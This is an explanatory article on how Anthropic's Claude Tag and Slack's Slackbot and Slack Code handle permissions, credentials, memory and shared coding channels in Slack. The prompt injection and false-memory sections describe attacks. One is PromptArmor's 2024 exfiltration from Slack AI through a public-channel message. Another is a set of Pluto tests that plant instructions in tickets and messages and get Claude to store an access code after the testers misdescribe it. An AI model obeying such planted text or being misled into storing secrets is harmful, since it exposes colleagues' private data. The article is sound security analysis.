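In Anthropic's example, a company has one bundle for reading data, one for changing code on GitHub and one for monitoring its systems. The platform engineers' channel gets all three. A sales analytics channel gets only the data bundle, and the incident channel gets the monitoring and GitHub bundles.

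Each bundle applies at one or more of three scopes: all of Slack, one workspace or one channel. A channel inherits everything the administrator applied to all of Slack and to its workspace, plus anything added to the channel itself. Because repositories accumulate this way, an administrator who has given a whole workspace access to a repository can't remove that access from one channel by attaching a smaller bundle there.

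If two credentials apply to the same service, Claude uses the one from the narrower scope. A company could give its workspace a read-only key to the data warehouse and give the data team's private channel a key that can also make changes. If the service rejects the channel's key, Anthropic says Claude does not try the workspace's key.

By default, the first credential an administrator adds for a service on the main connectors page works in every workspace and channel as soon as they save it. To limit it to one channel from the start, they can add it from that channel's page or through a bundle. After saving it, they can also switch it off for all of Slack and choose the channels that should keep it. Someone who connects the finance system in a hurry could open it to every public channel, and in most workspaces any member can join those. Anthropic therefore advises administrators to keep powerful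 credentials in private channels. This limits only where the credential works, and Claude can still carry some of what it learns in public channels to other channels through its memory.

Owners can also attach a bundle to every channel whose name fits a pattern, such as starting with "inc-" for incidents. This saves work during an emergency, when a team may open a new channel and need its tools at once. Anyone who can rename a channel can therefore also give it the incident tools or take them away.

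A connector has no setting to limit Claude to particular folders or projects, so Claude can access whatever its account can access in that service. To give Claude access to only one folder in Google Drive, an administrator has to share only that folder with Claude's account. Anthropic therefore recommends a separate account for each service and warns against connecting an employee's own login.

The warning matters because the software did not prevent the mistake. Tenable reported in July that, for services such as Google Drive, a bundle reused the sign-in of the administrator who had connected it. An administrator who signed in with a personal work account would have let everyone in the channel read that account's files through Claude. Anthropic had said this kind of indirect access was impossible.

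### How the proxy keeps keys away from Claude

Suppose someone asks Claude to chart last week's sign-ups. Claude writes a query in its sandbox, and the query passes through Agent Proxy, a checkpoint between the sandbox and other systems. The proxy checks the destination against the administrator's rules, takes the matching credential from a separate store and adds it to the request. The data warehouse returns the figures, and Claude posts the chart. According to Anthropic, neither the model nor the sandbox ever receives the credential.

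If an administrator has allowed a website but set no credential for it, the proxy passes the request on unchanged. If nothing allows the site, the proxy blocks the request, and Claude names the site in the thread so that an administrator can add it. By default, a new installation can reach a list of sites where programmers download software. Administrators can also limit what Claude can do with a credential, for example by letting it read records but not delete them.

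GitHub requests and web searches take other routes. GitHub requests go through a separate proxy that limits Claude to the repositories an administrator has granted, although Claude may still be able to copy public ones. Web searches run on Anthropic's servers, so Claude can quote a page it found in a search and then report that it can't open the same page.

The proxy makes it very hard for anyone to steal a key through Claude, even with prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document mislead the agent. But the proxy does not check whether the person asking should see the answer, so anyone who can get Claude to run a permitted query gets the result.

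For some cloud systems, Claude can prove its identity with a signed token, described in Anthropic's *Identity token reference*, so the company has no stored key to protect or replace. The token names the customer's organization and the agent making the request.

### One channel with three people

Suppose an engineer, a product manager and a contractor, all full members of a Slack workspace, work on an online shop's checkout in a private channel. An administrator has given the channel a bundle that lets Claude read the checkout repository. Of the three, only the engineer can open that repository on GitHub.

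The product manager asks Claude how the shop calculates discounts. Claude reads the code and explains it without checking the product manager's own permissions on GitHub. The product manager or the contractor could also ask Claude to post the file itself. The engineer already had this access and gains only convenience. Anthropic calls this result "unusual" but a necessary step for agents that a team shares.

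Slackbot's response depends on whether the company has connected it to GitHub. Slack did not list GitHub among the available apps when it opened Slackbot to outside tools in June, but a company can connect its own server. If that server requires each person to sign in to GitHub, Slackbot can explain the code to the engineer and will refuse the other two.

People without access to the code may still learn what it does. Once Claude Tag has posted its explanation in the channel, Slackbot can find that message for anyone who can read the channel. Slackbot checks who may see the message, but doesn't need to check who may see the code it describes.

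| Person | Claude Tag, with the repository attached to the channel | Claude Tag, after the administrator removes the repository | Slackbot, with personal GitHub sign-ins |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Engineer | Can have Claude read the code | Can't use the code in the channel, but can in a direct message | Can have Slackbot read the code |
| Product manager | Can have Claude read the code | Can't get the code | Can find only what others have posted about it |
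| Contractor | Can have Claude read the code | Can't get the code | Can find only what others have posted about it |

The third column shows what happens if the administrator follows Anthropic's suggestion to limit a channel's access to what its least-privileged member has. Two of the three people don't have access to the repository, so Claude loses access to it in the channel. The engineer can still message Claude privately, where Claude works with the repositories connected to the engineer's own account. But the three can no longer examine the code together, which was the reason for putting Claude in the channel.

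The advice also assumes that one member has the fewest rights. Suppose the product manager can open customer records that the engineer can't, and the engineer has other access that the product manager lacks. Neither then has the fewest rights, so Claude would have to be limited to what everyone in the channel may open. In a large channel that might be little more than Slack itself, and the administrator would have to redo this whenever someone joined. Such limits are also in tension with Anthropic's statement in the same article that the teams that benefit most grant Claude generous access from the start.

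The administrator could instead limit who can ask Claude questions. On the Enterprise plan, an owner can restrict Claude Tag to people with certain roles, which the contractor might not have. But Anthropic offers no list of permitted users for a single channel, so the contractor would lose Claude everywhere. The contractor could also still read the answers Claude gave to the others. A separate private channel for the engineers would be simpler.

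#### If the contractor is a guest

Many companies give contractors guest accounts. By default, Claude stops answering in a channel when a guest joins, so inviting the contractor as a guest would stop Claude from answering the engineer there too.

In July, according to Anthropic's *Restrict where Claude Tag operates*, the only alternative to blocking Claude in guest channels was to allow it there with its usual access. Anthropic has since added a middle setting, "Channel only", which removes the repositories, connectors and instructions Claude inherits from the workspace or from all of Slack, but keeps those an administrator attached directly to the channel.

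The name may give administrators too much confidence. In this example the administrator attached the repository directly, so a guest contractor could tag Claude and have it read the code. If the channel had inherited the repository from the workspace, Claude would withhold it from all three people, including the engineer, while the guest remained. A third setting, "Full access", also keeps the inherited access, and only an owner can choose it.

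Guests can read what Claude posts, whatever the setting. Claude stops searching the rest of the workspace while a guest is present, because the results could include messages the guest isn't allowed to see.

Anthropic describes guests tagging Claude, which seems to conflict with Slack's rule that guests can't use AI apps and agents. If Slack applies this rule to its own assistant, a guest contractor couldn't use Slackbot. It would be safer for a company to test with a guest account before relying on guests having access to Claude or being blocked from it.

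### What the logs show

When Claude uses its own account to change a customer record, the customer database logs the change under that account and doesn't record who asked for it. For code changes, the requester is easy to trace because each pull request Claude opens from a channel links back to the Slack thread. For other tools, an investigator may have to match the time of the change with a conversation.

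According to Anthropic's current guide for administrators, "There is no per-action log of every task and who asked." Their activity page lists scheduled work, memory and network events, and the exported list of network events can miss requests. The guide contradicts *7 Claude Tag Security Risks* (Borah, 2026), which says that Anthropic's own log connects each task with the person who requested it.

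Enterprise customers with Anthropic's Compliance API, a data feed for auditors, can get closer to a full record. They can read transcripts of Claude's sessions, including people's prompts and the results from each tool. Companies on the Team plan have to rely on the Slack thread and the other tools' logs.

### What security companies object to

Three security companies published criticisms of this design during the summer, and all of them sell products for the kind of problem they describe. Their account of how Claude Tag works largely matches Anthropic's documentation, but they disagree with Anthropic about how dangerous the design is and whether Anthropic's controls are enough.

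Writing for Oasis Security, Dern (2026) argued in *Claude Tag* that a "Slack invite is now an access grant." In Dern's example, a marketer joins a private channel for a product launch, where Claude can use the company's data warehouse and two code repositories. The marketer has never had access to the warehouse, but asks Claude how many business customers signed up last week and gets the figure. The marketer could also ask Claude to read the source code, along with any keys that programmers had left in it. The proxy would not protect those keys, because it protects only the ones that administrators have put in its store.

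Tenable was more cautious, arguing that an invitation gives the new member no permissions of their own because the administrator has already fixed what Claude can reach. That is correct, and it makes some difference in practice, since the marketer gets no account in the warehouse and can no longer direct Claude in the private channel after leaving it. But for someone who only wants a figure, Claude's answer is as useful as an account, so Dern's description is closer to what the company's data owners would experience.

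The two companies still give similar advice. Tenable tells customers to review each channel's membership together with its bundle, and to let only named administrators add people to sensitive channels. It also recommends using each person's own permissions where the task allows.

Borah, who works for the security firm Akto, called the problem a "confused deputy", an established term for a program that has more authority than the person instructing it and uses that authority on their behalf. In Borah's example, a product manager has Claude reverse a software release that the manager could not have reversed alone. This can happen only if an administrator has given Claude that power in the channel. The risk is still a good reason to treat permission to change things more strictly than permission to read them, since a mistaken change can affect customers immediately.

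Dern's other main complaint was that access outlasts its purpose. After the launch, the channel goes quiet, but Claude keeps its credentials until an administrator removes them. Oasis has an interest in this complaint because it sells software that issues temporary credentials. Still, forgotten permissions are a familiar problem in large companies, and a whole channel shares Claude's permissions.

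Anthropic treated Tenable's report as a question about the design. Tenable submitted it on 30 June through HackerOne, a service for reporting security problems to companies. Anthropic replied in a little over two hours, explaining the access model. Two days later it said it had passed Tenable's comments on the setup process to the product team.

It had already announced two additions in its June article. One would let a user approve a single sensitive action without permanently widening Claude's access. The other would let Claude act only if both the channel's permissions and the user's own allowed it. Claude would then refuse to answer the product manager's question about the code but still answer the engineer's. This would settle most of Dern's objection, although the product manager could still read the engineer's answer in the channel.

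This plan also shows that Claude can have its own accounts and still check who is asking. In early December, however, Anthropic still told customers that what Claude can do in a channel "never changes based on who asked", so companies that need this check can't count on it yet.

### Personal connectors in channels

Anthropic has since allowed Claude to use personal credentials in channels. When someone makes a request in a channel, Claude can now use that person's own connected tools, such as a calendar or a private Drive, according to Anthropic's documentation. A blogger's reference page, also called *Claude Tag*, dates the change to 24 September.

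In Anthropic's example, an employee asks Claude in a channel to find a free half hour on Thursday afternoon. Claude shows a prompt that only the employee can see. The employee can allow the request, allow it but approve the result before Claude posts it, or refuse. Claude does the work with the employee's permissions and under their name. If a colleague asks the same question, Claude can offer to use the colleague's calendar but not the first employee's. Routines and other work that Claude starts by itself can't use personal connectors.

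In June, Anthropic argued that a channel could never expose private documents because it contained no personal credentials. That argument no longer holds as stated, because a channel can now contain them. The protection now depends on the approval prompt and on Claude following the right person's instructions. Anthropic says it has designed Claude to treat other people's messages in the thread as information about the task, not as instructions, but this is a weaker assurance than having no credentials to misuse.

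An employee is probably more likely to reveal something by accident. Everyone in the channel can see an answer drawn from a private document. The employee can choose to review every result before it's posted. Otherwise, Claude posts the answer if an automatic check finds nothing sensitive, such as salaries, health information or legal advice. Anthropic calls the check "a screen, not a guarantee", and it doesn't test whether the other people in the channel could open the original document.

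Administrators on the Enterprise plan, but not the Team plan, can require employees to review every result. Neither plan has a switch that turns the feature off for the whole organization. An administrator who wants to keep a service out of channels has to manage that connector in the organization's general settings.

The change also weakens Anthropic's first reason for agent identity. When one person asks for something only they can open, Claude now uses that person's permissions, even in a channel with other people. Claude still needs separate accounts for scheduled work, and they remain useful for tools the whole team shares.

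Personal connectors do not resolve the security companies' concern, because they only add to what Claude can access. In the checkout channel, the product manager and the contractor can still have Claude read the repository through the channel's bundle.

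## What the assistant remembers and who can influence it

Permissions determine what an agent can open at a given moment. Its answer also depends on what it kept from earlier work and on instructions someone wrote for it in advance. Anthropic and Salesforce call all of these "context", but these sources go wrong in different ways, and different people can correct them.

### Search, memory and standing instructions

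Suppose a sales team agreed in a Slack channel last month to stop offering discounts to new customers. An agent might know this because it found the message by searching the channel, because it saved a note at the time, or because someone added the rule to the instructions it reads before every task.

When a team changes its mind, a search can turn up the newer message along with the old one. A saved note stays the same until someone corrects it, and written instructions stay in force until the person responsible edits them. If the team deletes the original message, a search no longer finds it, but the note remains.

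Slackbot relies mainly on search. When Slack promoted Slackbot's June update, it contrasted Slackbot with assistants that know only what users have told them, and wrote that "Slackbot has been in the room all along." In practice, when a user asks about a decision made last month, Slackbot looks it up.

Claude Tag makes more use of notes and instructions. Each thread keeps the administrators' instructions it started with, so changes apply only to new threads. Any member of a channel can also have Claude save a note there, and a note can work as an instruction. One of Anthropic's examples is "remember for this channel: reports go out as tables". This means an employee who can't change the channel's settings can still change how Claude works for everyone in it.

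Slackbot's closest equivalent is the skill. Slack lets owners, administrators and appointed skill managers verify skills and assign them to groups. Slackbot uses a skill only for people who have it in their own list.

### What Claude Tag keeps

Claude Tag saves notes when someone asks it to, and on its own while it works, for example when people in a channel make a decision. Separately, Anthropic stores a transcript of each session. Claude can go back to the transcripts of earlier sessions in the same channel, but it can't search their full text, so users have to name a topic or a time period.

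| Record | What it holds | Who can change or delete it | How long it lasts |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Claude Tag's channel notes | One channel's conventions, decisions and responsibilities | Anyone in the channel, or an owner | Until someone deletes them |
| Claude Tag's workspace notes | Conventions for the whole workspace | Claude adds to them from public channels; an owner can edit or delete them | Until someone deletes them |
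| Claude Tag's transcripts | Messages, files, data from connected tools and everything Claude did | An owner, but only in bulk | Until an owner deletes them, or for a set period on the Enterprise plan |
| Slackbot's memories | One user's preferences and current projects | That user | No stated period |

The transcripts are the largest of these records. According to Anthropic's *Data lifecycle and deletion*, they include the conversation, attached files and whatever Claude retrieved from other software. If a company has Slack delete messages after 90 days, Anthropic may therefore still hold some of them a year later.

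At first, Anthropic set no automatic limit on how long it kept transcripts. Owners on the Enterprise plan can now have it delete sessions after a chosen period of inactivity, from 30 to 36,500 days. The setting applies to every channel and does not delete Claude's notes. Anthropic also warns that letting a subscription lapse does not delete any data.

No setting deletes the transcript of a single thread with Claude. If an employee pastes a customer's medical details into a thread and then deletes the message, the details stay in the transcript. To remove them, an owner can delete everything Claude has stored for that channel, including its notes and routines, or ask Anthropic for help.

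Because Claude Tag keeps these records, Anthropic doesn't offer it to organizations with Zero Data Retention, under which Anthropic doesn't store their data. It also isn't available to organizations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

### What Slackbot keeps

Slackbot keeps a separate memory for each user. Slack divides it into preferences, such as a concise writing style, and topics, such as a marketing programme the user is working on. Slackbot checks the user's Slack conversations for new material every week. The user can read, edit and delete entries or turn off automatic collection. They can separately choose whether Slackbot refers to their past conversations with it.

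Slack stores the recaps that its AI features write for 90 days and doesn't store ordinary summaries, but its list of retention periods doesn't include Slackbot's memories. Slack promises that its AI features use only Slack data the member can access at the time of the request. If Slackbot saved a topic from a private channel and the user then left that channel, the promise would seem to require Slackbot to stop using the topic. Slack doesn't explain how Slackbot would do this, but the user can delete the saved topic by hand.

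### Whether the records train a model

Slack bans the use of customers' data to train third-party language models, and this ban applies to Slackbot. However, Slack states in its *Privacy Principles* that its systems still analyse messages and files to develop simpler machine learning models, which recommend emoji and channels.

Whether Anthropic can train models on Claude Tag conversations depends on the account. Claude Tag's customers have business plans, and Anthropic's commercial terms from 2025 bar it from training models on their content. Direct messages are a possible exception, because an employee may have connected a personal Claude plan to Slack. The rules for individual plans, described in Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, would then presumably apply, and the employee's privacy settings would determine whether Anthropic could train on the conversation. Companies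 concerned about this may want to check which accounts their staff have connected.

### A customer's secret in two sales channels

At the launch, Anthropic told customers that Claude's memories would "stay scoped to the channels defined by the administrators" and that a Claude set up for sales would not pass memories to one set up for engineering. Fortune (2026) reported the same assurance about human resources and engineering. But an earlier version of Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* said that Claude automatically shared memory from public channels across the whole workspace, so analysts could ask in their channel about a decision from the data engineers' channel.

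These statements are compatible only if sales and engineering work in private channels or separate workspaces. Anthropic did not mention this condition in its announcement. An administrator who gave two public channels different tools could reasonably have expected the channels' memories to be separate too.

Anthropic has since narrowed the sharing. Each channel now has its own notes, which Claude reads only while working there. Claude can also write workspace notes from public channels, but not from private ones. It uses these notes throughout the workspace, including in private channels.

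Suppose a sales manager writes in a public sales channel that a large customer may cancel its contract in March, and an engineer later asks Claude in the engineering channel which customers are at risk. Claude can use its note about the customer to answer only if it saved the note for the whole workspace rather than for the sales channel. The note belongs with the sales channel because news about one customer isn't a convention for the whole workspace, but Claude may be the one deciding where to save it.

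The engineer may get the answer even if Claude saved nothing, because Claude's keyword search of public channels could find Maya's original message. Anthropic now tells administrators, "Isolating a credential doesn't isolate what Claude knows."

The launch promise therefore still doesn't hold for public channels. The harm is limited because the engineer could have found the message with Slack's own search. However, Claude might mention the cancellation when the engineer had asked about something else, and a workspace note would remain even if Maya deleted the message.

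If Maya writes in a private sales channel instead, Claude saves the news only in that channel's notes, and a search from the engineering channel doesn't find the message. Pluto Security, which sells security software for AI, tested this in its own Slack workspace. A fact saved in a private channel did not come up in a public one. Claude also refused to summarize a private channel for a member who asked from outside the channel. These results support Anthropic's promise about private channels.

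If the sales team later makes its private channel public, Claude's notes stay with the channel and Claude keeps reading them, so new members could ask what it saved while the channel was private. Under the earlier rule, Claude stopped reading those notes after such a change. The team should now have Claude list its notes and delete the sensitive ones before making the channel public. If a public channel becomes private instead, any workspace notes Claude saved from it stay shared until an owner deletes them.

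### Prompt injection

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and its reading material in the same form. According to Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026), models treat an administrator's guidelines, a user's request and other text almost identically and have no built-in way to tell them apart. A sentence in a document can therefore affect the model as if the user had written it.

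An agent in a workplace chat is more exposed to attack than a chatbot with a single user. It reads text from many people, including customers who send support tickets, and it may be able to open confidential records or change other software. An attacker without that access can try to misuse the agent's access.

In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reported such a weakness in Slack AI, the search and summary service Slack offered before it rebuilt Slackbot. It showed that someone could use a message in a public channel to extract data from private channels they had not joined. The attack only worked if an employee with access to the data clicked a link in Slack AI's answer.

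*Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via indirect prompt injection* (Willison, 2024) records Slack's first reply, which was that members are meant to be able to search public channels. This was true but didn't address the problem that Slack AI could follow instructions it found there. Slack released a patch the day after the report appeared, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. Candid.Technology's *Slack AI found vulnerable to prompt injection* reported that Salesforce had no evidence of unauthorized access to customers' data.

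The incident is poor evidence about today's Slackbot, which is a different product. But it shows that Slackbot's main protection, checking the user's permissions, has limits, because the employee in PromptArmor's demonstration was allowed to see everything Slack AI read.

Claude Tag did well in tests that Pluto ran while the product still used Opus 4.8. The testers put harmless instructions in Slack messages, GitHub issues and project documents, then gave Claude ordinary tasks that involved reading them. Claude refused every instruction to take an action the user hadn't requested. In one test, it had to summarize a support ticket that contained an instruction to set up a daily routine. Claude summarized the bug and explained that it would create a routine only if the user asked for one directly.

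Part of this resistance comes from the product's design. When Claude reads a channel's history, the text is labeled as untrusted data. When the testers tried to make Claude send information to an outside website, it refused, and Agent Proxy would have blocked the connection anyway.

Pluto cautioned that it had tried only a limited set of attacks and that a model doesn't always respond the same way. An attacker needs to succeed only once. The results may not apply to the models customers can choose now. Limits on what Claude's accounts can do are more dependable, because they still apply if the model makes a mistake.

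Slack says Slackbot's guardrails include safety instructions for the model, checks on links, and filters for requests and answers. Administrators can choose among three filter settings. The default is meant to block prompt attacks and hateful or illegal content. "Maximum" is also meant to stop people from profiling colleagues, for example by their performance. "None" removes the filters but keeps the other guardrails. Slack gives no figures for how often these measures stop an attack, so they can't be compared with Pluto's results for Claude Tag.

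### False memories

If someone has Claude save a statement that is wrong or later becomes outdated, Claude can repeat it to a person who has no reason to doubt it, even if the note contains no hidden instruction. The model's ability to recognize suspicious commands does little to prevent this, because the note looks like any other fact about the company.

Pluto had one user save an invented fact in a public channel. A second user, who had never belonged to that channel, asked Claude about it in another channel, and Claude repeated it word for word with a link to the original message. Later, Claude brought up the fact in reply to an open-ended question that didn't mention it, and also revealed that other people had recently asked about it.

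The experiment took place under the earlier rule, when Claude shared memory from public channels more widely. Today the invented fact would reach the second channel through memory only if Claude saved it as a workspace note. This could still happen, because Claude can save workspace notes from any public channel, and by default anyone in the workspace can use Claude there.

Claude screens what it saves. It refused to store a value that testers called an access code and warned them that the team shared Claude's memory. It then stored the same value after they described it as harmless. The check can therefore stop an employee from saving a secret by mistake, but it is weak protection against someone who lies about what the value is.

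Most false memories will probably be accidental. An agent that remembers last year's refund limit could give customer service staff the wrong figure for months. Anthropic advises teams to have Claude review its notes regularly, and suggests doing so weekly. Claude can remove a note about a repository that no longer exists, but it may not be able to tell that a manager changed the refund limit in a meeting, so someone on the team still has to read the notes.

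Slackbot's memory can be wrong too, since it draws on conversations in which colleagues may be mistaken or joking. An error in what Slackbot remembers for one person doesn't automatically affect anyone else's Slackbot, but fewer people are likely to notice it. In a Claude Tag channel, a memory error can mislead everyone in the channel, though any of them can correct it.

### Taking the memory to another agent

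Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan objects that the more Claude Tag learns about how a company works, the more switching to another product resembles losing a colleague. The newsletter writer alphasignalai discusses this objection in *The Real Claude Tag Question Is Context Ownership*.

This objection has some merit, because Anthropic leaves Claude Tag's notes and transcripts out of an organization's data exports. Enterprise customers can read the transcripts through the Compliance API, but these are long records of past work, and someone would need to pick out the useful parts for another agent.

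Claude's notes are short pieces of text, so a team switching to another agent can ask Claude to list them and copy the answer. An owner can also open the memory files of each workspace and channel. Copying the notes becomes tedious with hundreds of channels, and the new agent may have no place for notes that a whole channel shares. Slackbot can import memories from ChatGPT or Claude, but only into one user's personal memory. Slack doesn't describe a way to export Slackbot's memories.

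Much of what Claude knows about a company is stored outside its notes. Messages stay in Slack, where Slackbot can search them, as can other agents within the limits Slack sets for outside firms. Code and documents stay in the company's other systems. The routines, permissions and instructions that administrators and teams have built up around Claude are harder to replace, because they would have to be recreated if the company switched to another agent.

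A company can make switching easier by keeping its important rules in documents or code repositories that it controls. Anthropic recommends this for long instructions, because they take up too much room in memory. Another agent could read the same files, and employees could review changes before they took effect. Disconnecting the workspace deletes the notes, so a company that leaves Claude Tag should copy them first.

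## Slack Code: channels where outside coding agents work

Slack Code creates code channels, which have members, messages and notifications like any other Slack channel and can be public or private. An agent usually opens the channel, names it after the request and posts its work there, such as code changes and working previews. A code channel ends with its task, unlike an ordinary channel, which lasts as long as its team or topic does.

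A thread can hold the same conversation, and Slack still recommends threads for quick questions, but they become awkward when a job is long. *Devin's Slack Etiquette*, from Cognition, gives the example of a session that runs for hours and disappears under 47 replies. Malte Ubl, chief technology officer of the web-hosting company Vercel, made a similar point at Slack's launch event, according to GoTranscript's *Slack Code Makes AI Coding a Shared Team Workflow (Full Transcript)*. A team may need to discuss a change's design, architecture and speed, and in a code channel each can have its own thread.

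People can read and comment on code in a code channel, but the agent writes the code on a computer elsewhere. Dotson (2026) reported in *Salesforce introduces Slack Code to bring agentic team coding into the open* that Slack's marketing chief, Ryan Gavin, expects engineers to keep doing the harder work in terminals and editors. Slack also suggests using code channels for work that doesn't involve code, such as writing a marketing plan or marking up a contract.

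### One bug, from report to repair

Cognition illustrates the process with a bug in its own web app, which cuts off the titles of work sessions when all its panels are open. Aidan tags Cognition's agent, Devin, about the bug in an engineering channel, and Devin replies within a minute that it is investigating. A colleague, Ido, asks that the fix look good on mobile too.

Two minutes later, Devin posts a pull request and explains that the bug occurred because the app limited titles to 140 pixels whenever a certain panel was open. Devin attaches a screenshot of the bug and a video of the repaired version, and tags Theo to review the code. Devin didn't need approval to open the pull request, because a pull request only proposes a change. Theo asks for one correction, and another colleague asks for the full title to appear when the mouse is over it. Devin makes both changes and tests the app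 again.

Meanwhile, the team wants to release the whole new layout, which is a bigger job. Devin opens a code channel for it, copies in Aidan's first message, tags the people involved and asks what is left to do. A notice at the top of the channel says that Devin can see and respond to every message and file in it.

The members can now open Devin's plan, screenshots and videos, and a code diff, which shows the lines Devin removed and added. Some agents also publish a live preview of a web page that people can try inside Slack. According to Slack, a member can click beside a line of code to comment on it, or send several comments together. People without technical training can correct the agent in other ways. *Slack wants to drag AI coding out of the terminal* (Nuñez, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a designer dropped a design file into the channel while Devin was working, and Devin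 used it.

The order of these steps varies. In the example from Salesforce's *Agentic coding is now multiplayer*, a product manager asks for a fix, and an engineer checks the diff and runs the preview before letting the agent open a pull request and merge it (add it to the main code). Claude Tag usually opens a draft pull request, which engineers can't merge until someone marks it as ready.

During the work, updates appear under the original message, so colleagues can follow along without joining the code channel. Once the repair is finished, the agent's software has to archive the channel, although Salesforce describes the channel as archiving itself. People can still search an archived channel's messages but can't add new ones. If nobody closes the channel, Slack removes it from members' sidebars after seven days of inactivity.

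Agents also differ in when they open a code channel. Claude Tag can open one when a user asks, according to Steigman and Bowman. Devin also opens them unasked when it judges a task large enough, which could create clutter if its judgment is poor. Cognition had a similar problem with an early version of Devin that watched ordinary channels, when a dozen messages about one unreliable software release started a dozen separate investigations. Devin now keeps a list of open issues for each channel it watches and checks whether a message is about a new problem before starting work.

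### What Slack supplies and what the agent's maker supplies

Slack supplies the shared space and its controls. The agent's maker supplies everything needed to understand, write and test the code.

| Part of the work | Slack | The agent's maker |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Conversation | Membership, notifications and search | The software that opens and archives the channel |
| Code | A view of the changes, with comments | The agent, the computer it works on and its connection to the repository |
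| Preview | A place to display it | The page or prototype itself |
| Progress | A status label and a stop button | The status to display |
| Memory | The record of messages | Whatever the agent keeps between tasks |

Code channels can look quite different depending on the agent. Vercel's adds a dashboard with a running summary and a timeline, and a separate tab for test results. Jaime DeLanghe, Slack's chief product officer, said on the podcast Chain of Thought that Slack had asked its partners to bring as much of their development tools into the channel as possible. She also said that Slack has no shared memory service for agents, so each agent's maker handles memory its own way.

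An agent needs access to a set of programming interfaces (APIs) and a permission called `code.channels:manage` to open a code channel. On 26 August, Maria Jose Hernandez, who manages Slack's work with outside developers, wrote that the APIs were in beta and available only to selected partners. At the launch event, Slack had told viewers they could build their own agents and demonstrated an internal one, Spec, designing a Halloween colour theme. Customers' agents could not yet open code channels, however. Slack plans to give all developers access but hasn't set a date.

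#### The Agents tab and Add to Slack

The Agents tab lists a user's agents and sessions from across Slack, including direct messages and threads. It shows which sessions are running and which are waiting for an answer, and users can stop an agent there. In a code channel, any member can also press the stop button beside the agent's "Working" label. Slack describes this as a pause that lets the team give a new instruction. Code the agent has already sent to GitHub would stay there, because stopping the agent doesn't undo its earlier work.

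Add to Slack is a quicker way to install an agent built elsewhere. For example, a company might make a support assistant with Lovable, a service that builds software from written descriptions. An employee then clicks a button, and Slack sets up the sign-in and the manifest, a file that describes the app and the permissions it needs. Salesforce named ten services that offered the button at launch, including n8n, LangChain and ChatGPT.

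An agent installed this way can talk to people in Slack, but it can't open code channels unless Slack has approved it to do so. Because installation is easier, administrators also have more reason to require approval for new apps.

### When ChatGPT became available

Slack Code had five founding partners: Anthropic, Cognition, GitHub, OpenAI and Vercel. Customers can use it on any Slack plan, but they need their own access to each agent. GitHub Copilot, for example, requires one of GitHub's business plans.

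Slack and Salesforce contradicted each other about whether ChatGPT, OpenAI's agent, was available at launch. On 20 August, Salesforce listed it among the agents that worked with the first release, and it did so again in an announcement from Singapore on 25 August (Salesforce, 2026). In their launch post, Steigman and Bowman invited readers to mention ChatGPT in Slack to open a code channel, but wrote further down that it would be "available soon". Hernandez repeated "available soon" on 26 August, and Slack names only the other four agents on its product page.

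The developers' version is more convincing because Slack decides which agents can use the interfaces and would know if ChatGPT was ready. ChatGPT was therefore probably a launch partner but not yet a working option. Its place among the Add to Slack services may have added to the confusion. Neither company has given a clear date for when ChatGPT will work in code channels, so customers should check before planning around it.

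### Does working in the open improve the code?

Slack argues that people who work alone with an agent get no pushback. If they misunderstand what a customer wants, their colleagues may only find out when the software is finished. Gavin expects teams to discard less work if they get feedback earlier. DeLanghe adds that people who disagree about a change will notice sooner if they direct the same agent. With separate agents, they may produce two versions that someone has to reconcile later.

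GitHub (2026) points to another benefit, which is that developers can see how their colleagues instruct an agent and learn from them.

These are good reasons to expect fewer mistakes about what to build. A designer can spot the wrong colour in a preview, and a salesperson may know that customers meant something else. The argument is weaker for mistakes in how the code works, because adding marketers who only look at the preview won't help find them. A checkout page can look perfect in a preview but charge customers twice if they click the button twice. Someone has to read the code or test that case to find the fault.

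Slack's main reported figure is that more than 70% of code channels open and close within a day. This measures how long the work took, but small repairs finish quickly with or without a code channel. Slack doesn't say how many of the changes engineers later had to reverse. Cognition reports a tenfold increase in merged pull requests, but this only measures the amount of output.

DeLanghe acknowledged that some launch partners at first doubted they needed code channels, because they were already producing code with agents in ordinary Slack conversations. Any benefit from working in the open may therefore come mostly from sharing the conversation, which teams can also do in a thread.

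The strongest criticism of Slack Code is about what counts as approval. The Next Web's *Slack launches Slack Code, where teams and AI agents build together* objected that "a thumbs up in a busy channel is not a code review". In a code review, an engineer reads the change, considers its effect on the rest of the system and decides whether to accept it. A thumbs-up could mean that someone has done all this, or only that they like the new feature. In a channel of 20 people, each person may also assume somebody else has checked the code.

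An engineer can review the diff line by line in Slack and have the agent correct each problem. But the review comments go into the channel as Slack messages, so they presumably wouldn't satisfy a GitHub rule that requires an approving review. The engineer would still have to approve the change on GitHub.

DeLanghe, Slack's product chief, agrees that the tool can't guarantee a good review. She said shared sessions work well when colleagues respect each other's expertise, for example by trusting the lead engineer on security and code quality. A team that reviews code badly will probably continue to do so in Slack. She also said that as soon as she mentioned the launch, someone asked her who owns code that a product manager ships. She had no single answer for all companies. Each team needs to decide this before it releases such code, because somebody will have to repair it if it fails.

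### Whose permissions apply

Will McKeon-White, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, called permissions "a persistent challenge for anything multiplayer", according to Okoone's *Slack code makes AI coding a team activity*. He described three approaches, all of which he considers flawed. An agent can use the permissions of the person giving it a task, have its own fixed permissions and let only some people call it, or take its permissions from the shared room.

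Each agent in Slack Code has its own rules for access. Claude Tag uses the channel's repositories, no matter who asks. Cognition says every user must link a personal account before calling Devin from Slack. Copilot users also link their GitHub accounts. GitHub says its existing permissions limit what Copilot can do, although the pull requests appear under Copilot's name. A designer who can direct Claude in a code channel might therefore be unable to start the same task with Devin.

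Salesforce tells customers that agents in code channels inherit Slack's permissions, so there are no new identities to manage. This may be true within Slack, but Slack's permissions don't determine who can change code on GitHub. Administrators still have to manage Claude's and Copilot's identities there.

Slack's staff also give different accounts of what ordinary members can do in a code channel. DeLanghe said people who join are signed in to a development environment, where they may immediately be able to save changes to the code. Hernandez wrote that people without such access can comment on the work, while the agent and authorized colleagues handle anything that needs further credentials. Both accounts could be correct for different agents, since DeLanghe said the details depend on how each agent's maker sets it up. A company can check by having someone from outside engineering join a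 test channel and try to change the code.

It should also check who can invite others. Any member of a code channel can add people, who can then read the conversation the agent brought into the channel and may be able to direct the work.

### Who enforces human approval

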